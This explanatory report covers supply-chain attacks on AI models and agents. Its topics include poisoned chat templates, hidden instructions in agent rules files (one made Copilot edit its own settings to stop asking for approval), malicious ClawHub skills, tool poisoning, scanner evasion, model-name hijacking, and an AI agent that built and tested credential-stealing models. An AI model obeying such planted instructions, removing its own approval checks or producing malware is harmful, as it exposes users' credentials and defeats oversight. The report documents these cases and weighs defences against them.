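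The download count can overstate or understate the number of people affected. Düzgün treats it as an upper limit because one person can download a file several times, but if a company downloads a model once to an internal mirror, many employees may use that copy.

The models were still online when Düzgün published on 27 November. Faisal reported on 28 November that Hugging Face had disabled all five, and gave a final count of 2,807 downloads. A Hong Kong news report by 黃, *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, dates the complete removal to 29 November. KIberblick queried Hugging Face's own interface that day and found all five disabled, but Faisal's report suggests they were removed by the 28th.

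KIberblick also found one of the timdedid files on Ollama, another site for sharing models, where it was still available on 29 November and had 173 downloads. Its hash matched Düzgün's, so KIberblick could identify the file without downloading it. Removing a repository also does not delete the copies on users' computers.

Both halves of the Mir2k method had been demonstrated before. Pillar had demonstrated poisoned templates, and *EvilModel*, a 2021 paper, had hidden malware in a model's weights. Düzgün found no earlier report of anyone attaching a program to a model and changing the template days later to use it. Attaching a program this way fails with a safetensors file, because the loader rejects a file with extra data at the end. However, a safetensors model has its template in a separate file, which an attacker can still change as in the Mir2k method.

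### Instruction files in a copied project

Programmers often copy other people's projects, including any standing instructions for an agent, such as which style to write in or which tests to run. The agent reads these instructions at the start of a session and treats them much like requests from its user.

In March 2025, Pillar described an attack through agent configuration files and named it the Rules File Backdoor. It affected Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and GitHub Copilot. Pillar used invisible characters to hide instructions in a file that looked like an ordinary style guide. The agent then added an attacker's script to the web pages it wrote, without telling the user. Neither product asked the user to approve the instruction file, though the user could still inspect the finished code. Both vendors replied that users are responsible for reviewing what the agent suggests.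 GitHub later began showing a warning on files that contain invisible characters.

A malicious instruction file works only if the model follows it, and only within the agent's permissions. But an agent that can edit files may be able to extend those permissions. In August 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that hidden instructions could make Copilot edit the project's settings, without needing the user's approval, so that it no longer asked before running commands. Microsoft fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-53773, the same month.

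Approval can also cover more than the user intends. Tracebit, a security company, reported in July 2025 that instructions in a project's documentation could make Google's Gemini CLI first ask to run a harmless search command. If the user chose to always allow that command, the agent would later run a longer one that began the same way but also sent data out. Google changed the program to show the whole command and ask again.

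### Settings that start commands by themselves

Project settings can be more dangerous than instructions because the agent program acts on them directly, regardless of the model's output. Hooks work this way. A list of tool servers can too, because each entry may include a command that starts the server, and an attacker can put any command there.

The security vendor Check Point disclosed several such flaws in 2025 and 2026. In each case, the victim copied or shared a project that contained an attacker's settings, then opened it with the agent.

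| Agent and flaw | What the file could do | When the user had a say | What the vendor changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cursor, CVE-2025-54136 | Run any command under the name of an approved tool server | Once, before the attacker changed the command | Any change to the entry needs new approval |
| OpenAI's Codex CLI, CVE-2025-61260 | Run the commands in a tool-server list at start-up | Never | A project can no longer redirect Codex to its own configuration in this way |
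| Anthropic's Claude Code, CVE-2025-59536 | Run the commands in a tool-server list at start-up | Too late, as the commands ran before the user could answer the trust question | Tool servers wait for the answer |
| Claude Code, CVE-2026-21852 | Send the user's access key to an attacker's server | Too late, as the key left before the user answered | The program makes no such requests before the answer |

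An attacker inside a shared project could exploit the Cursor flaw by adding a harmless tool server, waiting for colleagues to approve it, and then replacing its command. Cursor had tied the approval to the server's name, so the new command ran each time a colleague opened the project.

Check Point also criticised Claude Code's hooks. Once users confirmed that they trusted the folder, the project's hooks ran without further confirmation. Anthropic responded with a clearer warning. Unlike in the two cases in the table, the user did consent, though perhaps without realising that this covered commands they had not been shown.

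Some editors can run a project's commands before the agent does anything. Cursor is based on Microsoft's Visual Studio Code, which asks whether the user trusts a folder before it runs the folder's automatic tasks. Oasis Security reported in September 2025 that Cursor came with this check turned off, so opening a malicious folder could run a command. Cursor kept the default at the time, saying that turning the check on would also disable features its users wanted. It suggested using a basic text editor to open suspicious projects.

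These were researchers' demonstrations, and the vendors fixed most of the flaws before the details became public. The fixes protect only people who have installed a newer version of the agent. The demonstrations don't show how many hostile projects exist.

### Using a separate template, and asking again after a change

ThreatRoundup recommends that teams supply a template they have reviewed instead of using the one embedded in the file. The insurer could take the base model's template from its original publisher, read it once, and use it for every quantised copy. That would have stopped both November attacks at the template stage, although the hidden program would still have been on disk. The insurer would have to check that the template suits the claims model, because a fine-tuner may have changed the markers or added tools, and repeat the work when the publisher releases a new version.

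A template can also improve security. Pillar tested one that removed false sender markers from users' messages and set those messages apart as untrusted. Together with safety instructions, the template raised seven models' refusal rate for jailbreaks by an average of 12.5%. Because the test combined the two measures, it is unclear how much the template contributed.

Trust prompts for agent projects are harder to get right because they appear when somebody first opens a folder, often to find out what it contains. A useful prompt would show the actual commands the project would run. Someone who only wants to look at an unfamiliar project can open it in a plain text editor, or run the agent on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or access keys.

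Approval also has to apply to a particular version. Mir2k's templates were clean for days before the account replaced them, and the attack on Cursor began with a harmless command. KIberblick advises teams to record the exact revision and hash of each model they have checked, distribute the checked file internally, and check every new version again. Asking users to approve agent settings again after each change serves the same purpose, but projects change often, and people who see the request every day may stop reading it. Showing only the changed lines would make each review shorter.

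Limiting what an agent can do helps even when a review fails. The timdedid instruction needed an agent that could run PowerShell commands, and it would have had little effect on one that had to ask a person first or had no command line. These limits apply to commands that the model requests, but not necessarily to hooks and tool servers, which the agent program may start with all the user's permissions.

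## How do malicious plugins and skills work, and how common are they?

Suppose the insurer now wants an agent that reads incoming claims, looks up the customer's policy and sends a reply. Within minutes, an employee could install a skill for reading scanned forms and a tool server for sending email, both written by strangers.

### What an agent does with an add-on, and with whose permissions

When a request seems to match an installed skill's description, the agent reads the skill's full instructions. *SkillsMetric* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) explains that agent programs typically insert a skill's text as if it were a user message and tell the model to follow it carefully.

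A tool server, by contrast, gives the agent a list of tools, with a name, a description and the required inputs for each. The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs, and the server runs the tool and returns a result. Whether the server runs on the user's computer or somebody else's, the model receives the description and the result, but not the code that produces the result.

Plugins and skills don't normally have their own accounts. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Not Mention This to the User* that installing a skill typically lets it do whatever the user can do on that computer, with hardly any checks. Snyk (2026), which sells tools that look for security flaws, lists what a skill can access in OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines: the command line, files, stored passwords and keys, the user's messaging accounts, and the memory that the agent keeps between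 sessions. A skill meant to read scanned forms can therefore also open the insurer's payment records if the employee has access to them.

### Harmful code, instructions and tool descriptions

Some malicious add-ons contain harmful code. A skill called math-calculator included a calculation script that gave an outsider control of the computer. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, found the same code in a malicious Python package, with only the outsider's address changed. Code in a tool server may run before the agent uses any tool. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) records a package that imitated the official tool server for the Postgres database and sent out the computer's name during installation.

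A skill can also do harm without containing harmful code, by getting the agent to do the damage with its own tools. One skill disguised as a link to Google Workspace included an instruction to download and run a "required" program first. Guo and colleagues compare this to a phishing email addressed to an agent.

An attacker can also spread the harm over several files. *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a troubleshooting skill whose instructions ask the agent to prepare a bundle of diagnostic files. A configuration file adds the user's cloud credentials to the bundle, and a script uploads the bundle to a remote server. Troubleshooting tools often collect and upload files, so a reviewer has to connect all three parts to recognise the theft.

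Attackers can also use tool descriptions to influence an agent, a technique security researchers call tool poisoning. For example, a postcode-lookup server could describe its tool as needing the customer's whole claim file. The agent would send the file and get the correct postcode back, and the employee might see only that the lookup had succeeded. The model reads the descriptions of all connected tools before it chooses one, so a hostile description can influence the agent even if the agent never calls that tool. The surveys discussed below count malicious skills, not tool servers, so they don't measure how common tool poisoning is.

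### An email tool that turned bad

An add-on can also become malicious after people have installed it. Postmark, a company that delivers email for other businesses, publishes the code of an MCP server that lets agents send email. In September 2025 somebody copied that code to npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, under the same name, postmark-mcp. The first 15 versions worked as described. Version 1.0.16 added a single line that sent a blind copy of every email to the npm package's developer. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) confirms that the copying began in that version. The emails still reached the right people, so an agent using the tool would have noticed nothing.

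The Hacker News' *First Malicious MCP Server Found* (2025) reports that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September. These dates don't fit the description given by Koi, the security company that discovered the change, which presented it as a warning that a tool can be legitimate for months before it becomes malicious. Koi sells a product for checking packages before installation. Users had little time to develop trust in the package itself, so they were probably relying on the developer's 31 other packages or on Postmark's name, although Postmark had never published its server on npm.

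Koi's estimate of the damage is also uncertain. Koi assumed 1,500 downloads a week and guessed that 20% were in active use, from which it estimated that about 300 organisations were affected and 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen a day. But The Hacker News reports only 1,643 downloads in total. The developer deleted the package after Koi got in touch.

If a skill fetches instructions or code from the internet while running, its author can sometimes change its behaviour without releasing a new version. Snyk found that 2.9% of skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, fetched content this way, as did 21% of the skills it had confirmed as malicious. An insurer that reviews such a skill and records its exact version therefore can't be sure that the skill will keep behaving the same way.

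### The ClawHub campaign

Daily submissions of new skills to ClawHub rose from under 50 in mid-January 2026 to over 500 in early February, by Snyk's count. Anyone with an instruction file and a week-old GitHub account could publish a skill.

Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) describes an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace. An OpenClaw agent helped, and the researcher Oren Yomtov checked every finding. They found 341 malicious skills, 335 of which seemed to belong to one campaign that Koi named ClawHavoc. *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub* (Underhill, 2026) reported the figures on 3 February.

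The campaign's skills had professional-looking documentation, with a prerequisites section saying that the skill would not work until the user installed another program. Windows users got a password-protected archive, whose contents antivirus software could not scan. Mac users had to copy a command from a text-sharing website. The command installed Atomic Stealer, which collects passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets, and which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. To reach people with cryptocurrency to steal, 111 of the skills posed as cryptocurrency tools. Another 29 had names similar to that of ClawHub's own software.

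The six remaining skills used other methods. Two hid a harmful command inside a working search function for a betting market, so the attack began only when somebody used the skill as intended. Another posed as a weather tool and sent out the file where OpenClaw keeps its access keys.

Koi kept scanning, and by 16 February it had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700.

### What the new screening missed

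OpenClaw responded by having VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, examine every skill published on ClawHub. The marketplace packs each skill into one file, computes its hash and looks up the hash in VirusTotal's records. If VirusTotal has not analysed the file before, ClawHub uploads it, and a language model summarises what the skill's instructions and scripts do. ClawHub then automatically approves the skill, attaches a warning or blocks the download. It repeats the scan every day in case a verdict changes. OpenClaw acknowledged that harmful instructions in ordinary language could still get through. ClawHub also added its own scanner, ClawScan.

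Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied the ClawHub marketplace from February to May 2026 and found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such skills and now lists Koi's product as one of its own.

Two of the five, published on 17 May, posed as assistants for a share-trading website. They used the same kind of fake prerequisite as ClawHavoc, with a different password-stealing program and a new server. ClawHub's audit had passed one and given no verdict on the other, although more than 300 earlier skills had followed the same pattern.

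A third skill delivered Atomic Stealer. Its author put the harmful command at the start of a documentation file and followed it with 22 megabytes of filler. Many scanners skip very large files to save time, and VirusTotal rated the skill clean. JFrog had described the skill publicly in March, but people could still download it in mid-May.

The last two skills made money in ways that an antivirus program would be unlikely to recognise. One, money-radar, offered advice on banks and brokers. Before each answer, it fetched a list of about 60 products from its author's website and told the agent always to use the links in that list, which earned the author a commission. The other, letssendit, had agents pay cryptocurrency into its operator's wallet to launch a new token. The operator could buy at the lowest price before giving the agents their share, then sell to outsiders who mistook the agents'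 activity for real demand.

ClawHub deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them. Unit 42 does not say how many skills it examined, so its result shows that the screening had gaps but not how large they were. Whether money-radar is malicious also depends on the definition, since another reviewer might call it undisclosed advertising. On 1 June, ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would also help screen skills. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the same month the EU's cybersecurity service, CERT-EU, described a separate OpenClaw skill, "DeepSeek-Claw", that tricked developers and agents into running harmful installation steps.

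### Why the counts differ so much

Estimates of how many skills are malicious range from about one in 600 to about one in eight.

| Who counted | Where and when | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Koi | ClawHub, early February 2026 | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi | ClawHub, 16 February 2026 | over 10,700 | 824 | under 8% |
| Snyk | ClawHub and skills.sh, 5 February 2026 | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
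| Liu and colleagues | skills.rest and skillsmp.com, January 2026 | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| Wang and colleagues | Seven registries, 2026 | 150,108 | 400 | 0.27% |

Skill authors publish directly on ClawHub, and the attackers of early 2026 concentrated on it. The two sites that Liu and colleagues used, by contrast, mainly index skills from public GitHub projects. The team also collected its data in January, before most of ClawHub's growth.

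Each total counts individual skills, so an attacker who uploads the same skill 300 times adds 300 to it. Without the ClawHavoc campaign, Koi's first result would be six malicious skills among 2,522, or 0.24%. Liu and colleagues attribute 54.1% of their cases to a single attacker who imitated well-known brands. Excluding those cases leaves about 72 malicious skills, or 0.07%. The two results then differ by a factor of about three instead of 75, so most of the gap reflects where one prolific attacker happened to upload.

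The methods of confirmation matter too. Liu and colleagues called a skill malicious if it showed at least one of six behaviours, such as stealing credentials or manipulating the agent, and if the way it was written pointed to intent. They narrowed down the candidates in three steps:

1. They searched the instructions and scripts for 14 suspicious patterns, with a language model to help with the instructions. This left 4,287 skills.
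2. They ran each of these several times in an isolated environment that held fake passwords and keys, and recorded what it did. Of the 4,287, 762 did something suspicious.
3. Two researchers independently read the logs and code of those 762, and confirmed 157.

The registries removed all 157, which supports the team's judgement about those skills. But the method can miss others, because the team assumed that the 94,093 skills without a suspicious pattern were probably harmless. The test environment also ran Linux and stopped each skill after 60 seconds, so it might have missed an attack that worked only on Windows or a Mac, as ClawHavoc did. Koi's method didn't depend on running the skills, because Yomtov could judge a fake prerequisite by reading it and following its link.

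Wang and colleagues used a program that traces how data moves between a skill's instructions, settings and scripts, then applies fixed rules and a language model to the result. It flagged 620 skills. The team read them all and judged 400 malicious, so more than a third of the flags were false alarms. The platforms had not yet confirmed that the 400 were malicious when the paper appeared.

Snyk and Koi examined ClawHub in the same week but reported different numbers of malicious skills. Snyk's count of 76 includes only skills that its staff confirmed by hand, and the true number was probably higher. Its automatic check for suspicious downloads flagged 10.9% of ClawHub's skills, close to Koi's 12%.

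Percentages can also mislead when they combine figures from different dates. Ou and colleagues cite Cisco as saying that ClawHavoc had planted over 800 malicious skills, roughly 20% of ClawHub. Koi counted a similar number among more than 10,700 skills, which is under 8%. The 20% would fit a marketplace of about 4,000 skills, so Cisco may have divided a later count by an earlier total.

### Flawed skills and malicious skills

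Snyk scanned 3,984 skills and found at least one security flaw in 1,467 (36.8%) and a critical one in 534 (13.4%). These are Snyk's most quoted numbers, but they are not counts of malicious skills. The flaws include access keys that an author left in the file by mistake. They also include reading web pages or other material written by strangers, which many useful skills need to do. An attacker can put instructions for agents on such a page, and a non-malicious skill will then deliver them to the agent.

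The correct figure for malicious skills is 76, although the headline of Snyk's own report refers to 1,467 "malicious payloads" and Wang and colleagues repeat the phrase.

The share of malicious skills in a marketplace is a poor guide to an ordinary user's risk, because none of the surveys weights skills by how often people install them. Snyk tells readers that a skill they installed in the past month had a 13% chance of containing a critical flaw, but that would be true only if people picked skills at random. Snyk's checks for critical problems flagged none of the 100 most popular skills on skills.sh.

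### Real attacks cover little of what is possible

Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills from public sources and found little variety among them. Two accounts had published 81% of the skills, and 86.3% relied on a fake prerequisite. A scanner that detected only fake prerequisites would therefore score well on this collection.

To test scanners more broadly, the team mapped the attacks that a skill could carry out. They listed nine kinds of harm that code can do, such as stealing passwords or encrypting files for ransom, and six more that target the agent's behaviour, such as making it ignore safety rules. They then combined these with different places to hide the attack:

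- Harmful code: 9 kinds of harm × 4 hiding places = 36
- Harmful instructions: 15 kinds of harm × 3 hiding places = 45
- A mixture of both: 9 kinds of harm × 3 arrangements = 27

This makes 108 combinations. A program generated skills for these combinations from known attacks and harmless skills, and the team kept the 3,214 that worked as intended when a real agent used them in isolation. Attacks through code succeeded 94.5% of the time, compared with 75.8% for attacks through instructions, because the agent did not always follow the instructions.

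The ranking of the 12 detection tools depended heavily on the test set. VirusTotal's recall, the share of malicious skills it finds, varied by 66.3 percentage points between parts of the collection. It ranked first on real samples, perhaps because antivirus companies already knew the software that the ClawHavoc skills installed, but near the bottom on the broader set. ClawHub relies on VirusTotal, so its screening probably works much better against a repeat of the last campaign than against a new kind of attack.

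In tests by Guo and colleagues, the best tool made specifically for skills found 98.4% of attacks that used code but a much smaller share of those that used instructions. They also tested tools made to check ordinary software packages or detect hostile prompts. Some of these found many malicious skills only because they flagged almost everything. One flagged 3,979 of 4,000 harmless skills.

The generated skills show which attacks a tool can recognise, but not how often anyone will use those attacks. Researchers also classify attacks differently. Guo and colleagues report almost no instruction attacks in their real samples, whereas Snyk found them in 91% of its confirmed cases. Much of this difference comes from fake prerequisites, which Guo and colleagues mostly count as imitation of a trusted program and Snyk also counts as deceptive instructions.

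### What a scanner can tell from reading a skill

Static analysis means inspecting a skill without running it. Chen and colleagues built a static scanner to find out where it fails. It scores each skill from 0 to 100 based on suspicious commands, unusual data, paths from password files to the network, odd combinations of software libraries, and differences between what the skill claims to do and what its code does. A score of 25 or more raises an alarm.

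They tested it on 2,000 harmless skills and 266 malicious ones they made themselves. It caught 93% of the skills that stole data, because sending data out usually leaves a recognisable trail. It caught only five of the 12 that worked through written instructions, and none of the 11 that destroyed files or locked users out of them. A command that deletes a folder looks the same whether the folder holds temporary files or a year's work, and only the skill's purpose shows whether the deletion is reasonable. The percentages are rough because there were so few examples of each attack, but this explanation does not depend on them.

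False alarms are a serious problem when malicious skills are rare. Chen and colleagues also ran the scanner on 138,133 real skills, and it flagged 2,414 (1.75%). The highest-scoring skills were mostly legitimate security tools, which contain dangerous-looking commands for good reasons. If 0.16% of the skills were malicious, as in the survey by Liu and colleagues, there would be about 221 malicious skills. At its 62% detection rate in the test, the scanner would catch about 138 of them, so roughly one alarm in 17 would be real. The scan covered only the instruction files and not the scripts, which contain most of the harmful code, so the real result could be worse.

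A language model, including the agent's own, can consider a skill's purpose. In a small trial by Chen and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 detected a problem in 69.3% of code attacks, but often continued with part of the task. It leaked a planted secret in one of 150 runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 12 of 236 runs, but it faced a different mix of attacks, so the comparison is rough.

Companies may not want to send their own code to an outside model for checking. Ou and colleagues therefore built a scanner around small models that run locally. Fixed rules first collect suspicious passages from the whole skill, and the model works out what the skill is supposed to do. It then judges whether the suspicious behaviour fits that purpose. The team reports a score called F1, which is high only if a tool both finds most malicious skills and raises few false alarms:

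F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The scanner's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, was 0.905 on the collection by Guo and colleagues but 0.807 on a benchmark of the real malicious skills that Liu and colleagues had confirmed. It took about 20 to 30 seconds per skill, which is fast enough for an insurer that installs a few.

### Skills that depend on other skills

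Even a careful check of one skill can miss the other skills and software packages it depends on. A skill for handling claims might include an instruction to use another skill for reading PDF files, which in turn installs a software package. Software packages usually list their dependencies in a standard file, but skills have no standard place for them, and authors may mention them anywhere in the instructions or scripts.

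Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Skills Are Not Islands*, built a program that extracts and follows these references from skill to skill, and ran it on 1.43 million skills. About 9% used another skill, 15% used software packages and 22% used an outside service such as a tool server. Between 60% and 78% of dependencies on skills with a security warning sign did not appear in the skill that the user would install, only further down the chain. For tool servers with possible weaknesses, the figure was 93%. A warning sign is not proof of malice, so these numbers measure how much a reviewer would overlook, not how many skills are dangerous.

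Names are little help in following the chain, because 58.73% of the skills shared their name with at least one other. An agent told to use "pdf-reader" could select a different skill from the one the agent's author intended, and an attacker could choose a name to cause that mistake.

People also tend to copy skills into their own projects. The copy often loses its link to the original, so it receives no corrections and remains if the original is deleted. Jia and colleagues found copies of clawhub1, one of the ClawHavoc skills, in a public GitHub collection and reported them to its developers. They recommend that anyone who reuses a skill record its source and exact version, and that installation tools warn about known problems anywhere in the chain. With such a record, the insurer could check whether its agents use a skill that has just been exposed as malicious, even under another name.

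## How do compromised models reach their users?

Hugging Face hosts millions of repositories, and a malicious one does no harm until somebody picks it. *Practicalities of Malicious Models* (5stars217, 2024) describes using such models in bug hunting and simulated attacks. 5stars217 worried more about the site features that lead people to run malicious files than about the existence of those files. The main concern was organisation accounts, because an outsider can set up one that engineers mistake for a real company's.

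### Names that look right

A model's full name on Hugging Face consists of an account name and a model name, as in `openai/privacy-filter`. Account names are unique, but anyone can register an unused one, and different accounts can use the same model name. Typosquatting means registering a name close to a well-known one in the hope that people will mistype or misread it. On Hugging Face, an attacker can do this by copying the model name exactly and changing only the account name.

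Software registries have dealt with imitation packages for years, and a small change to a popular package's name is a warning sign there. *I see models being a whole other thing* (2023) points out that such changes are normal among models. People who fine-tune or quantise a model often add a word or number to its name. A checker made for software packages will therefore catch some imitations but miss those that look like ordinary variants.

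In June 2025, researchers presented a count covering all of Hugging Face. They compared 1,020,755 models with the 100 most downloaded and found 1,574 "potentially malicious" imitations, but only 10.4% of these (about 164) had suspicious and harmful characteristics. Among 219,812 datasets they found 625 cases of typosquatting, and 42.2% of those they sampled showed signs of deliberate impersonation. Of 127,011 organisation accounts, 302 fitted a typosquatting pattern, but only 4.8% of these showed clear malicious intent.

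The figure of 1,574 is therefore mostly a count of similar names, not attacks. It also leaves out imitations of models outside the top 100, such as the insurer's claims model.

*Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) warns that attackers can register repository names that AI assistants tend to invent, so the attack can work without a person misreading a name.

### The false OpenAI privacy filter

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text, such as customers' names in insurance claims. By 7 May a fake version, published by an account called Open-OSS, was first on Hugging Face's list of trending repositories. HiddenLayer, which sells security products for AI systems, describes how the fake worked in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026).

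The attacker had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word. The main difference was an instruction to download the repository and run a script included in it. On Windows, the script fetched and started a program that took screenshots and stole browser passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and other files. On Mac and Linux, the attack failed without any visible error.

The theft began only if somebody ran the script, but several things made it easy to trust. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the instructions presented the script as a way to install what the model needed and start it, as many genuine projects do. The copied description still linked to OpenAI's real documentation, so a cautious user who followed the link would have found nothing wrong. The script also ran some harmless code first, with a dummy model and fake training output, to look like a real loader. OpenAI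 had released the model only weeks earlier, so few people would have known what its normal installation looked like.

The script fetched its next command from a public text-storage website, so the attacker could change the attack without editing the repository, which did not contain the harmful program.

HiddenLayer reported the repository to Hugging Face, which removed it. HiddenLayer also found that another account had uploaded six repositories on 24 April, each with a nearly identical script. Their names suggested they were versions of popular models such as Qwen and DeepSeek.

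### Popularity that nobody earned

The fake privacy filter repository received about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thought both numbers were almost certainly inflated to make the repository look legitimate.

The evidence is stronger for the likes than for the downloads. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 504 had names made up of a first name, a surname and three digits, and another 153 had an adjective, a noun and four digits. Only ten fit neither pattern. HiddenLayer's report gives no such breakdown for the downloads, so it doesn't show how many came from real people. Even so, heise online's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository* states in its opening summary that the repository was downloaded over 240,000 times.

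Automated accounts can attract users to a repository by pushing it up the trending list. People who browse the list will see it, and some will take its position as a recommendation.

Attackers have also faked popularity on GitHub, where users give projects stars. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports on a campaign that JFrog discovered in late November 2026. It used at least 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces, which are pages for hosting demonstrations, and 1,559 GitHub repositories. The campaign's accounts gave one another about 340,000 stars, or roughly 200 per repository. Visitors looking for Roblox cheats ended up on a fake download page with instructions to copy and run a command that installed a password stealer.

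A game cheat would fool few companies, but the same accounts could promote a fake model. Checking an account's age would not have helped much, because most of the 175 accounts that hosted the Hugging Face pages had been opened the previous year. They created all the pages in a single day.

The insurer can follow the link to the repository from OpenAI's own website instead of searching the hub or browsing its trending list. This would have avoided the fake privacy filter, however popular it was.

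### Stolen publisher accounts

If an attacker steals a publisher's access token, even users who follow the right link can download a compromised model, because the attacker's files appear under the publisher's real account, with its history and followers.

Credentials can leak from the hub or from the publisher. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) reports that after the July 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face verified that its own published software was clean. The company still urged users to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity as a precaution.

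A publisher can also lose a token by installing a malicious model. HiddenLayer told anyone who had run the false privacy filter's script on Windows to wipe the computer and replace every credential stored on it. Developers who try out new models often publish their own, so a password stealer aimed at them could give an attacker several trusted accounts at once. HiddenLayer does not report that this happened.

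### Abandoned names

An attacker can sometimes get a trusted name by waiting until its owner gives it up. In 2025 Unit 42 described this attack as Model Namespace Reuse. Zhao and colleagues had already cited a report by the company Legit Security on a similar attack, which it called "AI Jacking".

Suppose the software company publishes its claims model as `claimsoft/letters`, and the insurer's program downloads the model by that name. If the company deletes its account, the download fails. But Hugging Face makes the account name available again, so a stranger can register `claimsoft` and upload a model called `letters`. The insurer's program then works again, but it downloads the stranger's files.

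The insurer has even less warning if another firm buys the software company:

1. The company transfers the model to the buyer's account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so the insurer's program keeps working.
2. The company deletes its old account, which it no longer needs. The redirection continues.
3. An attacker registers the old account name and uploads a model under the old model name. Hugging Face now finds a real repository at that address, so it stops redirecting and supplies the attacker's model.

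The program works throughout, and nobody at the insurer has to change anything. SC Media notes that this version may be less likely to arouse suspicion because it causes no downtime.

Large cloud companies also copy models from Hugging Face into their own catalogues. Unit 42 found several models in Google's Vertex AI and several in Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry whose original Hugging Face accounts no longer existed. For each service, the team registered one of the abandoned account names and uploaded a model containing remote-control code. When the team deployed the model through the catalogue, the code ran and gave them access to the machine hosting it.

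On Google's service, this machine was a container with limited access to anything else. On Microsoft's, the team obtained the permissions of the hosting environment, which it described as a first foothold in the customer's Azure account. The team removed the harmful code from both models after the demonstrations.

Google's catalogue had shown a green tick beside such models. The tick meant Google had verified that the model would run on its service, but a customer could easily have thought it meant the model was safe.

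Unit 42 told Google about the problem in February 2025. Google now scans daily for models whose original accounts have disappeared, and marks them so that customers can't deploy them. Unit 42 also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face but describes no comparable change by either. When it published, it warned that the risk remained. Kaggle, a data science site that Google owns, also listed several vulnerable models.

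Ordinary software projects were also exposed. Unit 42 found thousands of public GitHub repositories that referred to models under names anyone could register. Some of these references were in places people seldom check, such as default settings and example code. Unit 42's parent company sells cloud security assessments, but the main defences Unit 42 recommends are free.

One defence is to specify the exact revision of a model as well as its name. A program that specifies only the name normally downloads the latest version, whoever uploaded it. Hugging Face stores each model in a Git repository, and Git identifies every saved version by a hash computed from its contents and history. An attacker who takes over `claimsoft/letters` starts a new repository and cannot feasibly create different files with the old version's hash. If the insurer's program requests the old version by its hash, the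 download fails instead of delivering the attacker's model.

Fixing a model to one revision doesn't protect an insurer if that revision was already malicious, and it can't bring back a model that its owner has deleted. Unit 42 therefore recommends scanning and verifying important models, then keeping a copy in the company's own storage so that a change of ownership on the hub doesn't affect it.

### An agent that published malware

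An AI agent can do much of the work of setting up fake models. On 24 November 2026, JFrog reported on a new Hugging Face account that had published a fake model called "llama-3.2-1b-tuned" (summarised in ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys*, 2026). The name suggested a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama, but the files contained a credential-stealing program instead of a working model.

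The program ran 14 seconds after the upload, on the same computer the upload came from. The agent was testing its own work, and the test sent the agent's secrets to Hugging Face, including an access key for OpenAI's models, a database password and its task list. From these secrets, JFrog concluded with high confidence that ARTEX, an agent built for attacking computer systems, had created, uploaded and tested the model. ARTEX was running on GPT-5.4. JFrog did not identify the person directing it.

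The first model carried harmful code in three places: Python files that ran if the user had enabled `trust_remote_code`, pickle files, and the chat template. Current versions of PyTorch block the pickle files by default, and Transformers blocks the harmful code in the template. A user with up-to-date software would therefore have been at risk mainly after enabling `trust_remote_code`.

Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published "mistral-7b-utterance". It contained configuration and code but no weights, so a scanner looking for dangerous pickle files would find nothing. Hugging Face showed no warning. The code searched for passwords and settings typical of servers that run models for many users, and JFrog thought it was aimed at one particular platform.

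A careful look would have exposed both fakes. Some of the code files had "evil" in their names, and a model without weights can't produce text. But an automated system that downloads models by name would run the code without detecting either problem, and an agent can produce new versions much faster than people can inspect them. Between uploading the two models, the account uploaded nine faulty repositories to test how software loads a tokenizer.

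Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the campaign's repositories the same day. JFrog found that no real victim's computer had sent stolen data to the attacker. The program was designed to store that data in the attacker's own Hugging Face repositories, and both places meant to collect it were empty.

### What a flag on a model means

Protect AI reports in *4M Models Scanned* that by 1 April 2025 its scanner had checked 4.47 million versions of models in 1.41 million Hugging Face repositories. It had found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models, or nearly seven per affected model.

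These counts can include harmless models. Protect AI treats any ability to run code as unsafe, whatever its author intended, because attackers can disguise harmful code as something innocent. It can therefore flag a model merely because the model's format allows code or because the model uses an unusual component. Palo Alto Networks' *Reporting New Threats* explains that the database sorts models into safe, unsafe and suspicious, and that users can dispute a finding.

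JFrog (2025) examined all the models on Hugging Face that scanners had marked "unsafe" because of their pickle files, and judged more than 96% of these warnings to be false alarms. Many came from harmless uses of `getattr`. More than 28,000 other models had the label "suspicious", including a legitimate one with three million downloads a month. JFrog argues that users respond by ignoring the label.

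JFrog had a commercial reason to stress its rivals' errors, since it was announcing its own scanner for the hub. Its figure is consistent with the many false alarms that academic teams have measured in pickle scanners. But it covers only one kind of warning, so it can't reliably show how many of Protect AI's 51,700 models are malicious. The remaining 4% may not all be criminal attacks either. In one model that JFrog gave as an example of a dangerous one, the hidden command only opened the Windows calculator, a test that a researcher might upload to prove that a model can run programs.

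The table compares these totals with counts of models that somebody examined and judged malicious.

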